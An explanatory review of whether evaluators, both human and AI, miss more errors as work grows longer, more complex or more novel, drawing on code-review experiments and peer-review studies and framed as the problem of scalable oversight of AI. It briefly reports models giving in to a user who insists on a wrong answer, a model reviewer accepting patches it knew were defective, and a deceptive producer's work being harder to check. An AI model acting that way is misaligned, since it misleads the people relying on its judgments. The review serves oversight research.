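# Does evaluator error grow with the novelty and complexity of what is evaluated?

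## What evaluator error is and how it is measured

Evaluator error occurs when a person, group or model misjudges a piece of work, either by accepting work that is wrong or by rejecting work that is right. Journal referees, code reviewers and engineers who sign off on a colleague's calculations all make both kinds of error. It is harder to study whether they make more errors as the work gets longer, more intricate or less familiar, because researchers struggle to establish who was right about the work that evaluators are most likely to misjudge.

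The question matters more now because developers train language models partly by having people, or other models, judge the output, and they rely on similar judgments after release. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the field's term, scalable oversight, for the problem of accurately supervising increasingly capable models. Its example is a model being trained to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has violated. A supervisor who reliably judges one-page answers may not be able to judge that work as reliably. If evaluator error stays level as output gets longer and more novel, people can delegate large jobs and inspect the results. If error rises, inspection becomes less reliable on the jobs where the producer (the person or model that made the work) is furthest ahead of everyone else.

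### Sensitivity, threshold and base rate

Evaluators make two kinds of error, which need separate rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that the evaluator accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work that the evaluator rejects. An evaluator who accepts everything has a false rejection rate of 0% and a false acceptance rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

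Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, accounts for both rates with two quantities, sensitivity and the threshold. It treats the evaluator's overall impression of each piece of work as a single noisy score. Scores for good work scatter around one average, and scores for bad work scatter around a lower one. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of scores around each average. The threshold is the score above which the evaluator accepts the work.

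An evaluator's scores for good and bad work can be modelled as two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with a standard deviation of one unit. If their centres are 3 units apart and the threshold for acceptance is midway between them, the evaluator accepts 93% of the good work and 7% of the bad. If the centres are only 1 unit apart and the threshold is still midway, the evaluator accepts 69% of the good work and 31% of the bad. If the centres are 3 units apart but the threshold is 1 unit above the midpoint, the evaluator again accepts 69% of the good work, but only 0.6% of the bad.

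| | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Share of accepted work that is good, if half of all work is good | The same, if a tenth of all work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 3, threshold midway | 93% | 7% | 93% | 61% |
| Distance 1, threshold midway | 69% | 31% | 69% | 20% |
| Distance 3, threshold raised by 1 | 69% | 0.6% | 99% | 93% |

Either change raises the false rejection rate from 7% to 31%. An evaluator whose distance has shrunk to 1 has lost much of the ability to tell good work from bad, while one who has raised the threshold has only become stricter. An author whose unusual paper is rejected cannot tell which change occurred, and neither can a researcher who records only rejections of good work.

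A researcher can calculate an evaluator's sensitivity and threshold from these two rates. Let G be the share of good work accepted and B the share of bad work accepted, and let z convert a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The standard formulas are d′ = z(G) − z(B) for sensitivity and c = −½[z(G) + z(B)] for the threshold's distance from the midpoint. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to models' refusals of unsafe requests. For the strict evaluator, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.006) is about −2.5, which gives a d′ of 3 and a c of 1. The formulas assume that good and bad work are equally spread out, which may not be true of real work. Papers also differ in what they count as a "yes". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) counts acceptance, as the formulas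 above do. Others count rejection, so a "false alarm" in those papers means that good work was rejected.

Real data show something close to the raised threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Half of the recommendations were right and half broke one criterion. The recommendation and the evidence were held fixed, and only the recommending assistant's account of its own checking varied, from no account to a long one full of assurances. Where the evidence did not name the restaurant that each review described, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 as the account grew. The drop came from false rejections, which rose from 39% to 60%. The models still caught at least 99% of the errors, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, which suggests that they did not become less able to tell right recommendations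 from wrong ones. The d′ figures are rough, since a catch rate so near 100% leaves little to estimate from, but the misses plainly did not increase. The effect varied by model, with one going from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two others barely changed.

Anyone who uses accepted work wants to know how much of it is good. That depends on the base rate, the share of all the work that was good before evaluation, and the table's last two columns show by how much. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 language models on nine sets of problems, defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. With a base rate of one tenth, the evaluator in the table's top row has a gain of 51 points, and the one whose distance has shrunk to 1 has a gain of 10. Producers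 fail more often on hard problems, so more bad work will get through even if both of the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

### Complexity and novelty

Complexity is the number of parts that the evaluator must understand and relate to judge the work. Most studies approximate it with a count such as lines of code or pages, which is crude, since the judgment of a long document may depend on one sentence. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner measure. Eight language models received logic puzzles in which a list of clues settles, say, who owns which pet, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Complexity was the smallest number of clues that together refute that answer, which a constraint solver had computed beforehand. Each puzzle came with an easy question and a hard one, so the list of clues stayed the same and only the number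 needed for the refutation differed. With extended reasoning switched off, the models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

Ordinary refereeing does not involve an insistent user, so the percentages will not carry over to it. The comparison between depths is still sound, because the user was equally insistent at every depth. On the hard questions, models gave in 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on puzzles they could not. When the team retested two of the models with maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any puzzle. In this experiment, complexity increased error only when a puzzle required more reasoning than the evaluator could do or was allowed to do.

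Novelty is how far the work departs from what a particular person or field already knows. A routine argument in number theory is new to a topologist who has to referee it, while an unpublished result may be familiar to a colleague who watched it develop. An editor can deal with the topologist's unfamiliarity by finding a number theorist, but when the work is new to the whole field, the editor has no better-informed referee to turn to.

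Unfamiliarity may raise one error rate without raising the other. Lu and colleagues paired models as solvers and judges, and found that the more a solver's answers resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. A judge might therefore wrongly accept fewer answers in an unfamiliar style and, if it is simply less likely to accept any answer in that style, wrongly reject more. However, referees' scores for unconventional research can be noisier as well as lower. Novelty and complexity also tend to occur together, because a new method isn't in any textbook and its author has to write out more. A study that compares "hard" with "easy" submissions may therefore be varying both.

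### Where the truth comes from

Nobody can compute an error rate without knowing, independently of the evaluator, which work was good. Researchers get that knowledge in four ways.

Researchers can plant errors in the work and record which ones the evaluators report. Chen and colleagues did this, and much of the research on code review depends on it. The researchers then know at least which errors they planted, though the work may contain others. But planted errors may be easier to spot than those producers make by accident, and easier still than those a producer wants to hide. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, evaluators could always see the review that exposed each error, so the near-perfect detection there doesn't show how well evaluators would find concealed errors.

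Using an answer key takes less work. Lu and colleagues scored most of their problems by comparing the final answer with a stored one. Such a key credits a right answer even when the argument for it is bad, so a judge's objection to the argument counts as a false rejection. Mistakes in the key also become mistakes in the measured error. The larger limitation is that a key exists only for problems somebody has already solved, which excludes most work that is new to its field.

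Some evaluations can be checked against later outcomes, such as a bridge cracking, a journal retracting a paper, or a user hitting a bug. The wait can be long and damaging. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists could synthesize before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Outcomes are also available mainly for work that somebody accepted and used. A design that the evaluator rejects never gets built, so a wrongful rejection leaves almost no trace. Studies of research often substitute citation counts for outcomes, but citation counts measure attention.

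Formal proof checking comes closest to certainty. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, and it applies the same rules to a strange or very long proof as to a short, familiar one. It certifies only the statement it received, so a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem the author meant. The checker can also fail. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, notes from a project that maintains test problems for automated theorem provers, observes that a verifier relies on other trusted systems and will miss faults if one of them is unsound. Its remedies are to leave the trusted system only small steps and to have provers check one another's derivations. Formal checking can't evaluate a bridge design or a legal opinion unless someone first turns the relevant claim into a formal statement.

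### More defects found, smaller share found

Larger work contains more defects, which can make comparisons between large and small work misleading. Suppose a reviewer finds 4 of the 5 defects in a 100-line program and 15 of the 50 in a 1,000-line program. The number found nearly quadruples, while the share found falls from 80% to 30%. With natural defects, a researcher usually does not know the totals, so the reviewer seems to do better on the larger program.

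Error in evaluating a whole work can rise or fall with the number of defects, even if the chance of missing each defect stays the same. Suppose the evaluator misses each defect with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If finding one defect is enough to reject the work, the chance of a false acceptance falls from 20% for work with one defect to 4% for work with two. If the evaluator must find every defect, the chance of missing at least one rises from 20% with one defect to 67% with five. A study of accept-or-reject decisions and a study of bug-finding can therefore correctly report opposite trends with size.

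The base rate of entirely sound works also falls as works get larger. If each part is independently sound with probability 0.99, a work of ten parts is entirely sound about 90% of the time, and a work of a hundred parts about 37% of the time.

### Why error might not grow

One reason to expect no growth in error is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit number into its two prime factors. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The two factors appear in Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, and any computer can multiply them in an instant. The multiplication is as trustworthy for 270 digits as for 20, whether the factoring method was old or new. Newsroom America's *Rumors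 of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes talk of a far faster method, with no public evidence for it. Such a method would make factoring easier but would not change the check.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes that AI systems do much of the work of making AI safe while people concentrate on evaluating it. This strategy rests partly on the principle that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Leike's examples range from formal problems to smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build. In his example from academic research, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. That agreement supports the principle less than it seems to, because two committees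 that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 63%, and committees that agree may have missed the same mistake.

We might expect the principle to cover novelty as well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the producer has to search a vast space, and novelty makes the search harder by pushing it away from familiar solutions, whereas the evaluator has only one candidate to look at. The same paper acknowledges that in open-ended work the evaluator can only judge quality approximately, which improves the average output but doesn't guarantee the quality of any single piece.

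Even if checking work is easier than producing it, checking can still become less reliable as the work grows. Reading a 400-page proof may take a hundredth of the effort of writing it and still let through more errors than reading a 4-page proof. Error stays level only if the check remains as reliable for larger work, as multiplication on a computer does.

Only some tasks have such a check. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logical satisfiability problems and school mathematics than on factual recall and specialist science, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) also offered no comparable saving. The evidence on facts is unsettled. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they checked these facts better than they produced them, but only within a certain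 range of exposure to the facts.

How easily a claim can be evaluated also depends on what kind of claim it is. One calculation can check that two numbers multiply to a third, but the claim that a program has no security hole covers every input anyone might give it. Someone who finds a hole can show it to the evaluator, who will usually see it quickly, but there is seldom an equally short way to show that none exists. Leike concedes much of this. Work by a producer who is trying to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate, and evaluators lose their best evidence if they dare not run the code. Leike writes that in that situation it could be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it.

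## Code review of small and large changes

In many software teams, a colleague reads each change to the program before it joins the shared code. The colleague compares the old and new versions, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change or asks for more work. Code review is convenient for studying the effect of size because the lines in a change are easy to count and researchers can plant bugs in it. Most studies of review, however, count only the defects that reviewers found and have no way to count the ones they missed.

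### An experiment with planted defects

The most direct evidence comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. They ran an online experiment for six weeks in 2017, and 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, completed all the reviews. Each participant reviewed one small change and then two large ones from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor. None had ever contributed to jEdit, and the researchers removed its name from the code so that nobody would be tempted to look up its bug reports.

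The changes were real but contained only three bugs between them, so the researchers planted 19 more, ranging from misspelled messages to a possible stall in code that runs several tasks at once. Participants could take as long as they liked. The researchers told them to look only for correctness errors and to report anything suspicious, even if unsure. The table's reading speeds and shares for each defect type are calculated from averages in the paper.

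| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Share found, defects visible in one place | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Share found, defects spread over several places | 76% | 35% | 21% |
| Average time | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
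| Reading speed, lines per hour | about 220 | about 1,230 | about 520 |

Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. They still found more defects in each large change than in the small one.

Both percentages depend heavily on which bugs the researchers planted, so they also compared one kind of bug, swapped arguments, across change sizes. In jEdit's file browser, a method (a named block of code that other code can call) moves a table column. It takes the column's old position first and its new position second, and the planted bug reversed that order.

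In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found the swap. Change A, one of the two large changes, contained two swaps. Of the 25 participants who reviewed A before the other large change, 9 (36%) found the first swap and 8 (32%) found the second. Nobody in that group who had missed the swap in the small change found either. Of the 25 who reviewed A last, 10 (40%) found the first and 8 (32%) found the second. The two groups' results were similar, so tiredness probably explains little of the drop from the small change.

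The number of lines doesn't fully explain how many defects reviewers find. Change A had twice as many lines as change B, mainly because it moved a lot of code, while B had more branching logic. Participants found 35% of the defects in each. The comparison is loose because the two changes had different bugs, but it fits the idea that line count only roughly measures how much a reviewer has to work out.

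### Defects that span several places

Baum and colleagues call a defect delocalized if a reviewer can find it only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. For example, a call with swapped arguments looks normal until the reviewer compares it with the method's definition elsewhere, which lists the arguments in the other order. A faulty boundary check is not delocalized, because the reviewer can see the mistake within the method that contains it.

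In the small change, the definition and the faulty call were in neighbouring blocks. In a change of several hundred lines, a reviewer may reach the call long after the definition has scrolled off the screen, and must then either remember the definition or suspect a problem and go back to compare the two.

The team expected reviewers with more working memory, the short-term store people use while processing information, to find more delocalized defects. They measured it in 45 of the participants with a test that involved remembering a series of letters while solving a sum after each one. Scores had a modest correlation with the number of delocalized defects found (0.24 on Kendall's scale, which runs from −1 to 1) and none with the number of other defects (−0.01). A good working memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalized defects, but many people with high scores found few.

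The table also shows that the share of defects found fell more for delocalized defects than for those visible in one place. From the small change to the large ones, it fell from 76% to 35% and 21% for delocalized defects, and from 50% to 35% and 41% for the others. The small change had only one delocalized defect, which may have been unusually easy, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But the direction matches the results of the logic puzzles of Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, where error rose with the number of clues a model had to combine.

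### Overload or less effort

Reviewers may have missed more in the large changes because they couldn't keep track of everything, or because they didn't try as hard. Giving them more time, or paying them better for it, might increase their effort, but it would help less if they couldn't keep track of everything.

If overload caused the drop in performance on large changes, the drop should have been bigger for participants with less working memory. Baum and colleagues tested for this and found nothing close to statistical significance, but with 45 participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

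Participants also showed signs of reduced effort. They reviewed the large changes more than twice as fast as the small one, and change A more than five times as fast, although some of that was reasonable because A contained so much moved code. On average, they spent 30 minutes and found 3.7 defects on whichever large change came first, compared with 21 minutes and 3.0 defects on the second. Review time predicted success better than anything else the team measured. Ten more minutes of reviewing was associated with about 0.7 more defects found, out of 22. However, writing up defects takes time, so finding more of them may partly explain the longer reviews.

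The prize may have encouraged haste. Baum and colleagues drew three winners of €200 from the participants who found more defects per hour than the median. Each further defect in a long review takes longer to find, so this rule gave participants a reason to stop early. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell overload from reduced effort.

Twenty-four people gave up during the first large review, and 13 more during the second. On average, these 37 had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change than those who finished. The published percentages therefore describe the more able and persistent reviewers, and the researchers expect change size to have a larger effect in a more representative group.

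The small change always came first, because it doubled as a warm-up. Practice should then have helped participants on the large changes, which makes the drop more convincing. But the only like-for-like comparison is of one type of bug, swapped arguments, in two changes. All the code was also unfamiliar to every participant, so the experiment can't show how much novelty matters, or whether developers who know a program well would show the same drop on a large change to it. Its outcomes also did not include false alarms (complaints about correct code).

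### Reviews at work

The best-known advice on the size of changes comes from a study at Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software carried out 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, over ten months ending in 2006. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded about 200 lines. The article recommends a limit of 200 lines, with a maximum of 400.

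Smart Bear made the reviewing tool and also analysed the data. The company had a commercial interest in the result, because one of the study's conclusions is that lightweight reviews of the kind the tool supports are effective. Its founder, Jason Cohen, discussed the study in an interview with Dr. Dobb's as part of his book on code review. The statistical methods are in the book, not the article.

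Even with an impartial analyst, the Cisco figures couldn't show that reviewers missed a larger share of the bugs in long changes, because nobody counted the missed bugs. Defects found per thousand lines would also fall if long changes had fewer bugs per line. That is plausible, since renaming something throughout a program, or adding a file that another program generated, produces many lines with little room for error. The reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so at least some of them were very long.

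Smart Bear recognized this problem in another part of the data. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews turned up hardly any defects. The authors might have caught their own bugs while writing the notes, or the notes might have made the reviewers less careful. The company read 300 of these reviews and decided that the authors had caught the bugs. The article describes no similar check on long changes and takes their lower number of defects per line as a sign of worse reviewing.

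The article also suggests that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Baum's participants reviewed change A faster than that and still found about a third of its defects.

In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby and colleagues (2014) analysed reviews from six established projects, including Linux and Apache. Changes were much smaller than Cisco's, with medians between 11 and 32 lines. The projects kept no record of defects, so the researchers counted how often reviewers interrupted quoted code in email discussions to comment on it, and called each interruption an issue. They then used a regression to estimate how the number of issues varied with the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of everyone involved.

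Doubling a change from 17 lines to 34 raised the number of issues by only 12%, so larger changes yielded far fewer issues per line. If bugs were proportional to lines, and issues to the bugs reviewers noticed, the share of bugs noticed would fall by 44% with each doubling. Baum and colleagues also think the result arises because reviewers notice a smaller share of the bugs in larger changes.

The 44% is almost certainly too high, though. Rigby's team left out changes that nobody discussed, so every review in the data has at least one issue, and the median review has only one or two. A two-line change with a single comment therefore counts as 500 issues per thousand lines, which makes small changes look better reviewed than they were. An issue may also be a question that leads to no bug. In the same regression, adding a reviewer came with 46% more issues, a much larger effect than doubling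 the length had. But controversial changes may attract more reviewers, so some of those issues might have come up anyway.

Bugs found later give a rough count of what reviewers missed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which reviewers failed to identify bugs in the changes they approved in 54% of reviews. A single figure for all reviews can't show whether reviewers miss more bugs in larger changes, but it does suggest that the miss rates in Baum's experiment were not caused by artificial conditions.

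### Splitting a large change

If large changes are hard to review, teams might do better to divide them. Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this on 28 people, 12 of them professional developers and the rest master's and doctoral students. The program was a version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. Participants first added three features to it, so they knew it better than Baum's participants knew jEdit.

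They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, with three planted bugs among them. The changes did two unrelated jobs. Some gave one of the player's enemies a new way of choosing its moves, and the others tidied up a method that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both jobs as one change, and the other half received them as two separate changes.

Splitting the change did not help participants find bugs. The 14 participants with the combined change found 20 of a possible 42, and the 14 with the separate changes found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups took about the same time and scored about the same on questions about the purpose of the code. Only one participant found the third bug.

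False alarms did fall, from six to one. In one of them, a participant with the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. The screen recordings suggest that people with the combined change looked less at the surrounding code, which might explain such mistakes. But the evidence is weak, because the result (p = 0.03) would not remain significant after a standard correction for the three outcomes that the team tested together, and because a single researcher decided which comments were false alarms.

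This does not contradict Baum's result, because splitting left the total amount of code the same. A participant with two changes of about 50 lines still had to review about 100 lines, and the whole task was smaller than either of Baum's large changes. The experiment tested whether sorting the code by purpose helps, not whether reviewers do better when they have less to review, can rest between parts, or can share the parts with colleagues.

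In their experiment, Baum and colleagues tried a remedy that takes even less effort: changing the order in which reviewers see the parts of each large change. The median participant found 10.1 defects per hour when related parts were kept together and 7.0 when they were scattered, but results varied so much between people that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Review of AI-written code

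AI tools have increased both the number and the size of the changes that reviewers face. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

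By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the median length had grown from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown only by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

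He and colleagues counted reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, and bug fixes that authors submitted soon after their own changes. They did not measure missed defects. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier.

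These figures can rule out a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. A change is reverted only if somebody notices the bug, traces it to that change, and undoes the change instead of patching it, so undiscovered security holes are missing from both counts. The company may also have used AI more for safe changes. The researchers adjusted for the length of changes when they compared AI-authored work with the rest, but did not report whether longer changes led to more reverts.

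It is also unclear how much of the decline in human review was due to length. The median of 61 lines is far below the 233 and 490 lines of Baum's large changes, and the share of pull requests with 500 lines or more rose only from 10% to 14% for the average developer, while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. When people did review AI-authored changes, they wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes of the same length and took about 20% longer. Reviewers at this company seem to have run short of time to review all the changes, rather than become careless with each one.

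Other work from 2026 measures attention or opinion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations that work on AI, reports a decline in human comments per thousand lines and interprets it as a sign of reduced attention. That may be right, but Rigby and colleagues found fewer comments per line on longer changes long before AI wrote code, so some of the decline could come from changes getting larger. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the number and size of AI-assisted changes can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) treats any change of more than 500 lines as a warning sign, so it assumes that size is harmful and cannot test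 whether it is.

None of these studies counts the bugs that human reviewers missed in AI-written changes, let alone how that number varies with size.

### AI reviewers on larger changes

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, count missed bugs, but the reviewers are AI agents, and the code dates from 2015 to 2026 and is not specifically AI-written. "Lights-off" refers to letting AI both write and review software with little human supervision. They test the agents on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change introduced a bug that a person later identified. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were fixed afterwards. The agent receives the project as it stood at the time and writes a review without being told that there is a bug. Three language models then vote on whether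 any of its findings match the known bug.

The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Across all agents, detection fell as changes grew. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines cut the odds of catching the bug by 41%. An agent that catches 72% of bugs in changes of average size would therefore catch about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed several kinds of file.

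Delocalized defects were as much of a problem for the agents as for Baum's participants. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running a test. The size of the project made no significant difference once the researchers had adjusted for the size of the change. An agent can apparently work in a huge program without much trouble as long as finding the bug doesn't require it to understand distant parts of the code.

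These are correlations, and the test may exaggerate the effect of size. Each case has one known bug, but a larger change probably contains others, and most of the agents listed only two or three findings per review. An agent that reported different, equally real bugs would score a miss. But the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so if large changes hide more unnoticed bugs, the true decline is steeper.

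The agents improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 in July. But much of the gain came from longer lists. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review and Opus 4.6 about two. Opus 5's top-ranked finding was the known bug in 42% of cases, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. Opus 5 may therefore be more willing to report uncertain findings as well as better at detecting bugs. The test can't separate the two effects because it has no count of false alarms, since a finding that doesn't match the known bug may still be correct. A model may also recognize a bug and still accept the patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 wrong patches, including 16 whose defect it had described.

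The test can't show whether humans or agents are more reliable. The human detection rate that Yang and colleagues give is 50% because they took half of the bugs from human reviews. They also calculate that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, by counting every bug that either one found. This assumes that people would review just as carefully with an AI review in front of them. The same paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

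The researchers also ran the test on 800 changes from two private company repositories, which the models could not have seen in training. Of these studies, this comes closest to measuring the effect of novelty, in the sense of code new to the evaluator. Performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. But the private code also differed in other ways. Only 22.8% of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and that difference accounted for a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may come from unfamiliarity, and some from an unfair advantage on the open-source projects, whose later bug fixes could have been in the models' training data.

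## How referees score unconventional research

Private code may be new to the model that reviews it, but it is rarely new to programming. Journals require research to be at least partly new to its field, so refereeing offers better evidence about novelty, though it is harder to tell whether the referees were right. Outside mathematics, where a proof either holds or fails, nobody knows at the time of review whether an unusual idea will work. Most researchers who study how referees treat such ideas have therefore measured scores and had to argue about whether those scores were mistaken.

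### Planted errors in ordinary papers

Mistakes are easier to count in conventional papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review: reform or revolution?* that the 221 who replied spotted a median of two weaknesses, that nobody spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number found. One group received the paper in the usual way, unaware of the experiment, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low numbers.

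Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

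Reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors overall than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them had noticed its biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning participants to treatments, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected it. Having several reviewers helps less than it would if they found errors independently. Three independent reviewers who each found 30% of the errors would together find 66%, but biased randomization was the most noticed error in all three papers, so reviewers' findings overlap.

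These papers were conventional in form, so referees miss most planted errors even without the added difficulty of novelty. Neither team compared them with unconventional papers. Planting the same errors in a routine paper and an unusual one would test directly whether novelty makes errors harder to detect. The main experiment on novelty instead measured how evaluators score ideas nobody has yet tried.

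### A randomized grant competition

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages, that put forward hypotheses and approaches. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at the $1 million in seed grants that followed.

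The team recruited 142 of the university's medical researchers as evaluators, and these evaluators had published an average of 101 papers each. About a third had published on the disease, another third had only a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals and scored them from 1 to 10 for their impact on "disease care, patients, or research". This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 evaluators per proposal. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and authors did not know who the evaluators were.

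Scores for the same proposal varied widely. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators explained 19%, so a proposal's score depended almost as much on how lenient its evaluator was as on the proposal itself.

Boudreau and colleagues distinguished two kinds of unfamiliarity and measured both with the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords. One kind, intellectual distance, is how far a proposal's keywords differ from those of an evaluator's own papers. The researchers represented the proposal as a list of ones and zeros, one for each possible keyword, and the evaluator as a list of how many of their papers carry each keyword. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is 0 if they share no keywords and 1 if they match in proportion. The researchers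 then ranked all proposal-evaluator pairs from the closest (1%) to the most distant (100%).

The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together before in about 21 million articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them were new, its novelty would be 9%. This figure is the same whoever reads the proposal. The team then ranked the proposals as before. The measure detects unusual combinations, whether or not they are sensible, but it would miss a proposal that challenged an accepted theory in familiar terms.

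Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Scores rose by 0.86 points from the closest evaluator-proposal pair to the most distant, after adjusting for each proposal's average score and each evaluator's leniency. In a simpler comparison, evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Because proposals were randomly assigned to evaluators, the researchers interpret distance as a cause of the higher scores.

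Scores rose with novelty at first and then fell, mostly in the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line fitted to the same data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, a gap of about one standard deviation of all scores.

That second result is much less secure. The researchers could randomly assign evaluators to proposals, but not novelty, so they had to adjust for the author's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as the number of references and figures. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or about 49 proposals at 14 scores each. Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks from 2.67 points to 0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no gap.

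Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding adjustments generally made the penalty larger. They would expect better adjustment to shrink the penalty if some hidden weakness of the novel proposals were causing it. This is a reasonable argument, but an estimate that grows tenfold with adjustment depends on having chosen the right adjustments, and 49 proposals are few for separating novelty from topic. Their working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), also described the result differently. It reported a uniform penalty, with each standard deviation of novelty lowering a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, whereas in the published version scores rise with novelty when novelty is low. A penalty for the most unusual proposals is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

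### Noise, private interest and limited understanding

Boudreau and colleagues compared three explanations for how evaluators respond to unfamiliar work.

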